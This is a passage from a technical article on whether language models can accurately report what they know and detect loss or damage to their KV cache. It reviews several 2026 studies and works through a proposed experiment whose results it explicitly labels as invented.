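All seven models became more accurate, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. Five of the six declines were small, and the two smallest models' judgements had been close to chance from the start. The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, whose judgements went from fairly informative to almost useless while its accuracy rose by 12 percentage points.

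A larger comparison on trivia questions came closer to testing lasting damage. Ordinary training on 5,000 questions raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on those questions from 68.0% to 87.4%, but its accuracy on 1,000 other questions fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. Its AUROC for predicting which of these other questions it could answer fell from 0.688 to 0.519, where 0.5 is chance, and it classified almost all of them as answerable.

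Fu and colleagues propose a remedy with three stages:

1. The model writes its own answers, and the training corrects only the words that are wrong. If it writes that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the training changes only the name. This left accuracy on the other questions at 67.9%, with an AUROC of 0.603.
2. The researchers save copies of the model during the first stage and train its judgements on all of them. The right judgement about a question may be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so the model can't memorise one label per question. AUROC rose to 0.770.
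3. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for reasoning briefly, judging whether it can answer, and then either answering or explaining why it can't. AUROC rose to 0.809.

The final model still judged that it could answer 43.2% of the questions it got wrong. An existing method reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the model without new facts, so the remedy mainly preserves a quality of judgement that was already attainable. The judgements also need retraining as the model is updated. Their AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 over three successive updates when the researchers trained them only after the first, but stayed close to 0.80 when they retrained them after each update.

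Training on other kinds of judgement has generalised further. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) made many slightly altered copies of a model and scored each on whether it answered correctly and whether it correctly judged what it knew. They then moved the model's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies and repeated the process. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the *d′* of these judgements rose from 0.20 to 0.93. The improvement also appeared when the model could answer "I don't know", a format it had not been trained on.

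Park and colleagues taught the same model new facts about invented events, then trained its judgements on ordinary trivia. Its *d′* on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised judging them. This does not contradict Fu and colleagues, because the model learned the invented facts before its judgement training and did not change afterwards.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's reports did keep up with changes in its behaviour. They trained Qwen3 8B to predict how its answer would change if a hint were removed from the question, using labels from the original model. The training also shifted the model's behaviour, which made some of the labels wrong. When the original and current behaviour called for different reports, the model's reports favoured its current behaviour 79% of the time. On two other tasks, the figures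 were 82% and 63%.

This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. When Guo and colleagues altered hidden states in ways that changed the answer, the report usually changed too, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.89. A report that draws on the same processing as the answer can change along with it, but a report based on separately learned signs of success may become outdated.

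### What a trained report must pass

A report can match its training labels perfectly and still be a poor warning. Before anyone relies on one, it should pass at least these tests:

1. **It predicts a measured loss of accuracy.** A correct bit count is not enough, because some quantized models work as well as the originals.
2. **It follows both natural and altered internal states while the text stays the same.** For Tang and colleagues, success only on natural states indicates causal bypass, and success only on altered ones indicates anomaly detection.
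3. **It works on kinds of damage that were absent from training.** It should also give no warning after harmless changes.
4. **It still works after later updates to the model.** Otherwise someone has to retrain and retest it each time.
5. **The training leaves the model's other abilities intact.** A warning system that causes the damage it should detect is of little use.

None of these trained reports has passed all five tests, and none concerned lost context. A report about context also has to separate failures caused by the loss from those that would have happened anyway, which low confidence does not do. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, the probability a model gave its own output predicted its failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80. But when used to distinguish failures caused by eviction from other failures, the same probability had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.54, compared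 with 0.65 to 0.75 for the surrounding software's estimate. If a model is trained only to predict its mistakes, users might therefore be unable to tell from its warnings whether restoring the context would help.

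## A complete test, worked through

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have removed or damaged entries in a model's KV cache and then asked the model about its condition. Two studies have each done only one of these steps, one by damaging the cache and the other by asking a similar question.

Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to refuse a question when compression had removed the evidence for its answer. In most experiments they deleted tokens from the prompt itself, so any reader could have seen the gaps. In one, the model read the whole text before the software evicted cache entries. The trained model responded appropriately, with a right answer or a refusal, 82.1% of the time, up from 18.6% without training. But refusing was appropriate in 366 of the 463 cases, so a model that refused everything would have scored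 79%. A rule based only on how much of the cache was left would have scored 93%. The model's refusals also described the available context as insufficient, and it never had to judge whether it had lost anything.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed the first turn of a conversation. They removed it before asking, in the next turn, whether anyone had injected a concept, so any evidence had to come from the cache. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model might detect such a change, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on the answer. This suggests that models may struggle to report damage to their context, because lost or corrupted entries are probably more like noise than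 like a clear concept.

The experiment below combines these methods with controls from earlier research on animals and models. Nobody has run it, and its results are invented.

### Questions and texts

The experimenter writes 1,000 short texts. Each has four passages of equal length about four made-up people, and a question that only one of the passages answers.

Each text also has a long version, with the same four passages spread through 32,000 tokens of unrelated notes, abandoned drafts and typing errors. The long version should look harder than the short one but be no harder to answer questions about. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, used filler about trees, roads and weather, and their models still answered almost perfectly when they could see the full prompt. But those prompts were only a little over 500 tokens long, so the experimenter has to test the padding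 again at 32,000. The padding passes if accuracy on the long versions is within, say, two percentage points of accuracy on the short ones. Some padding will pass by luck, so the texts that pass need a second check on fresh runs before their padding counts as harmless.

The model should be open-weight and use ordinary attention in every layer. Some newer models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, also carry information forward in recurrent layers, and deleting cache entries leaves that information in place.

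### Six operations on the cache

The model reads the text with its full cache. Before the question arrives, the software carries out one of six operations, chosen at random:

1. It reads out the whole cache and writes it back unchanged, which makes a sham trial.
2. It deletes the entries for the passage that the question needs.
3. It deletes the entries for one of the other three passages.
4. It deletes entries at random until the model gets as many questions wrong as it does after losing the needed passage.
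5. It deletes the needed passage and rebuilds all later entries without it.
6. It rotates the cached keys, which changes their direction but not their length.

Operations 2 and 3 change the cache in the same way. If the software deletes the passage about one person, a question about that person becomes hard, while a question about another should stay easy. A model that detects only that something is odd should report equal trouble in both cases. Keeping the size of the deletion constant also makes the rule that scored 93% on the compression task fail.

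Operation 5 corresponds to the trials in which monkeys had no sample to remember. The user can still read the passage in the visible record, but the cache retains no information about it. Deleting the passage's own cache entries is not enough to achieve this. After a secret code dropped out of the cache in DeLise and Cromelin's experiment, Mistral 7B still picked it from four options 97% of the time and Muse Glimmer 100%, because the entries for later tokens had been computed while the code was visible. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports a similar leak, in which a model reproduced 35 of 100 names that had appeared only before the cached part of a prompt.

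Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, show how to remove such traces. They hid some records from Qwen3-32B and asked questions that depended on them. The model answered 82.3% of the questions correctly when the later cache entries stayed as they were, and 44.8% when the researchers recomputed those entries with the records hidden. Closing the gap in the cache without recomputing the entries made almost no difference. *Memory as a cache* (2026) notes that masking entries in place does not produce the state of a model that never read the text.

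To test transfer, the experimenter holds back rotation, a kind of damage Hossain and colleagues used on older models, and doesn't use it when choosing prompts or training a model. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari's results show why this matters. Training on the deletions of one compression method improved performance by 53 percentage points on that method but by only 21 on SnapKV, which chooses different tokens. Adding SnapKV's deletions to the training raised the improvement on SnapKV to 53 points, but that result no longer measured transfer to an unseen kind of damage.

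### Several answers from one damaged cache

A monkey can either take a test or decline it, so researchers have to compare different trials. Software can copy the damaged cache and put a different request to each copy, and no response can then influence another:

- One copy reads the question and says whether it can still access the information it needs. Another gets the reversed wording, and the experimenter averages the two.
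- One copy reads the question and can answer it for one point or decline for half a point.
- One copy chooses which of the four passages to read again before it sees the question. Guessing finds the deleted passage 25% of the time.
- One copy has to answer the question, which measures the damage.

The experimenter measures the spoken report by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. The text-only observer is an intact copy of the model.

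The wording needs its own pilot study. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model did no better than chance when they asked directly about an injection without any explanation, but it was right 68% of the time when they asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed especially prominent. The explanation that helped this model reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The experimenter should therefore choose the wording separately for each model, using texts kept out of the main test, and then keep it fixed.

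### What each explanation predicts

The long texts need only the sham operation and the deletion of the needed passage, which makes eight conditions in all. The table gives invented report rates for three idealised models: one that monitors its access to the information, one that responds only to surface cues, and one that detects anything unusual.

| Text | Operation on the cache | Wrong answers | Reports of a problem: monitoring | Cue-reading | Anomaly detection |
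|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Sham | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Long | Sham | 5% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Short | Needed passage deleted | 65% | 55% | 10% | 30% |
| Long | Needed passage deleted | 65% | 55% | 60% | 40% |
| Short | Other passage deleted | 5% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Short | Random entries deleted | 65% | 55% | 10% | 80% |
| Short | Needed passage deleted, later entries rebuilt | 95% | 80% | 10% | 15% |
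| Short | Keys rotated | 65% | 55% | 10% | 80% |

The monitoring model's reports vary with the share of wrong answers, while the cue-reading model's vary with the text. The anomaly detector responds to how much the cache has changed, and somewhat to messy text. It reports random deletion most often because the software must delete far more entries at random to cause the same loss of accuracy. It reports little after the cache is rebuilt because the surviving entries are consistent with one another.

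A real model will probably mix these strategies. The comparisons therefore matter more than how closely its results match any one column.

### One outcome and its verdict

Suppose the experimenter decides in advance to treat a *d′* between −0.3 and 0.3 as negligible, then tests all 1,000 questions in every condition. The experimenter calculates *d′* by comparing each kind of damage with sham trials on texts of the same length.

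| Text | Operation on the cache | Wrong answers | Reports of a problem | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Sham | 5% | 8% | |
| Long | Sham | 6% | 31% | |
| Short | Needed passage deleted | 65% | 39% | 1.13 |
| Long | Needed passage deleted | 65% | 66% | 0.91 |
| Short | Other passage deleted | 5% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Short | Random entries deleted | 64% | 36% | 1.05 |
| Short | Needed passage deleted, later entries rebuilt | 96% | 52% | 1.46 |
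| Short | Keys rotated | 65% | 12% | 0.23 |

The model's reports clearly depend on surface cues. On sham trials, it reports a problem for 31% of the long texts and 8% of the short ones, although its answers are almost equally good on both.

But cue-reading can't explain the effect of deletion. The observer reads the same text whether or not the software has deleted anything, so its predictions can't differ between the two conditions. In the short texts, deleting the needed passage raises the report rate from 8% to 39%. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for *d′* is 0.99 to 1.26.

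Anomaly detection doesn't explain the reports either. Deleting another passage disturbs the cache just as much but gives a *d′* of only 0.12. The effect is negligible because its interval (−0.03 to 0.28) lies inside the margin. Random deletion removes many more entries than deleting the needed passage but reduces accuracy by about the same amount. The report rates are also similar, at 36% and 39%, which suggests that the reports depend on the loss of access and not on the number of entries removed.

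The reports should also identify which answers are wrong. Suppose the model loses the needed passage and then gets 650 of the 1,000 short-text questions wrong. It reports a problem on 340 of those 650 questions and on 50 of the 350 it gets right. Its answers are then wrong 87% of the time when it reports a problem and 51% of the time when it doesn't. Some questions may be easier to guess, so the experimenter should also check that the reports still predict errors in a regression that controls for the observer's estimate and the model's accuracy on texts that never contained the passage.

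The model's choices agree with its reports. It chooses to reread the deleted passage in 41% of trials, above the 25% expected from guessing. When it can decline to answer, it answers 520 of the 1,000 questions and gets 300 of those right (58%), compared with 35% when it has to answer them all.

Rotated keys are the exception. The model gets 65% of the questions wrong but reports a problem in only 12% of trials. The interval for *d′*, from 0.08 to 0.38, includes values both inside and outside the margin, so the experiment can't establish whether the model detects this damage at a useful level. It does show that the model detects rotated keys much less well than missing entries.

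This model monitors whether it can access the information a question needs, but it also reports trouble because a text looks long and messy. Its warnings are useful when cache entries are missing but unreliable when entries are corrupted. The model gives no warning for 61% of the short texts with a deleted passage, so the lack of a warning does not mean the context is intact.

### Results that would remain ambiguous

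A model may correctly report that it can't find the answer even though it hasn't detected any loss, since it might give the same report about a text that never contained the passage. To separate these cases, the experimenter can include such texts and offer three answers: the information is accessible, it was given but is now inaccessible, or it was never given. If the model chooses "never given" equally often for deleted and absent passages, it can detect that the information is missing but not that it was lost. This resembles the objection that a monkey may be uncertain about where the food is without thinking about its own memory.

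After the software rebuilds the later entries, the cache is nearly the same as if the passage had never been there, apart from an unexplained gap in the positions. "Never given" may then be the best answer any model can give, even though the user can see that it is false. After ordinary deletion, later entries may still contain traces of the passage. If the model answered "now inaccessible" after deletion but not after rebuilding, it would probably be using those traces.

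If the model reports a loss equally often whether the deleted passage is the one the question needs or another one, that would suggest anomaly detection. But a model that notices a loss and can't tell which passage the question needs would produce the same result. The rereading choice helps here, because a model that chooses the deleted passage more often than chance has some information about where the damage is.

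A model might also report damage only in long texts. It could have a signal of damage in both short and long texts but be more likely to report it when the text looks long, or it could have a signal only in long texts. The first-token probabilities may distinguish these explanations, since they can show a small change in short texts even when the model always answers that nothing is wrong.

If no operation affects the reports, there may be nothing for the model to detect. *MomentKV* (2026) points out that after eviction, attention divides its weight among the surviving entries and the deleted ones have no further effect. A classifier trained on the hidden states, as in Ferrara's study, can check for a difference between damaged and sham trials. If it finds none, the null result is weak evidence about whether the model can report damage that does leave a signal.

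### How the experiment can fail

Damage can be so severe that the model no longer understands the question. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, a method that removed half of the numbers in each cached key made all 951 previously correct answers on 16,000-token texts wrong. On another task, it turned an answer into the word "The" repeated. Hossain and colleagues' perturbations cut a reading-comprehension score from 77.4 to 7.2. A model in that state might say "yes" or "no" roughly at random.

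The experimenter can guard against this in three ways. The software should never delete the instructions or anything after the text. Each damaged model should answer a few control questions that don't depend on the passages, such as whether water contains hydrogen, and the experimenter should discard settings that change these answers. Finally, the damage should be moderate. The lightest compression that Qiu and colleagues tested turned 7% to 10% of right answers wrong, depending on the task, and the heaviest turned 36% to 46% wrong. Heavier settings give more failures to report, provided that they don't change the control answers.

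The experimenter must measure damage by the model's answers, not by which cache entries survive. In Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari's experiment, the untrained model still had 80% of the cache, including the evidence for all 69 questions, but answered only 1 correctly.

The damaged cache can also change how the model reads the question, which Ferrara treats as a separate explanation from monitoring. Ferrara's solution is to stop the intervention before the question begins, but here the experimenter can't restore the deleted entries without undoing the damage. The best substitute is to ask control questions worded like the real one. For example, the experimenter could ask the model whether it can access the information needed to name the capital of France. If deletion makes it say no, the reports reflect a changed reading of the question or a general tendency to say no.

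A model's own output can also reveal the damage. Using separate copies of the cache keeps failed answers from influencing the report, as long as the reporting copy doesn't write out any reasoning first. If the experimenter lets it reason, the observer must see that reasoning too.

Dropping runs with unreadable answers leaves an unrepresentative sample if those answers are more common in some conditions than in others. In Ferrara's pilot tests, Mistral 7B gave no readable report in 17% to 33% of runs, depending on the condition. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" gives a result for every trial, though the experimenter should check that the two words together have most of the probability.

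The most common failure is probably running too few trials. Ferrara's simulation suggests that with 32 questions, the 95% interval for *d′* would be about 1.2 wide, so an estimate of 0.5 could be consistent with no ability or a strong one. In the worked outcome, 1,000 questions reduced the width to about 0.3. These have to be different questions, because repeating the same 32 would show little about how the model would do on others.

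Eight conditions with 1,000 questions each and five copies of the cache require 40,000 short continuations. The model can read each text once and the software can save the cache for reuse, which reduces the compute needed. The model has to process part of the text again only in trials with rebuilt entries.

### Testing a closed model

An outside researcher generally can't alter a closed model's KV cache and can vary only the text, so the test has to compare contexts of the same length that degrade the model's performance by different amounts. Paired runs measure the loss, and the model reports on the state of its context before each answer.

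These trials can't include a true sham, because any version that does more damage is also a different text. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the comparison with an observer, and the observer is harder to choose. A second copy of the closed model that reads the same long text is degraded in the same way and may have the same internal signal as the model under test, so a tie between them would not rule out monitoring.

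A better observer is a different model given many examples of the closed model's successes and failures. It can read the text in short pieces, which keeps its own context clean. Suppose the closed model's reports predict its errors with an AUROC of 0.70 and this observer reaches 0.62. The reports contain information that the observer missed, but a stronger observer might find it in the text.

If researchers imitate cache damage by leaving a passage out of the text they send, they test whether the model notices a gap in what it reads. This is useful for agents whose software trims their history, but anyone who sees the shortened text could notice the gap too, and the results may not carry over to a damaged cache. With 80% of the tokens kept, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari's trained models responded appropriately 65.8% of the time when they read shortened text, and 31.5% of the time when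 they read the full text and the software then compressed the cache.

A positive result on a closed model can therefore support only the claim that the model's reports predict its errors better than the best observer tried so far. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to use the warnings. To find out whether the warnings depend on the model's internal condition, the company that runs the model would have to do the cache experiment itself or let outside researchers do it.
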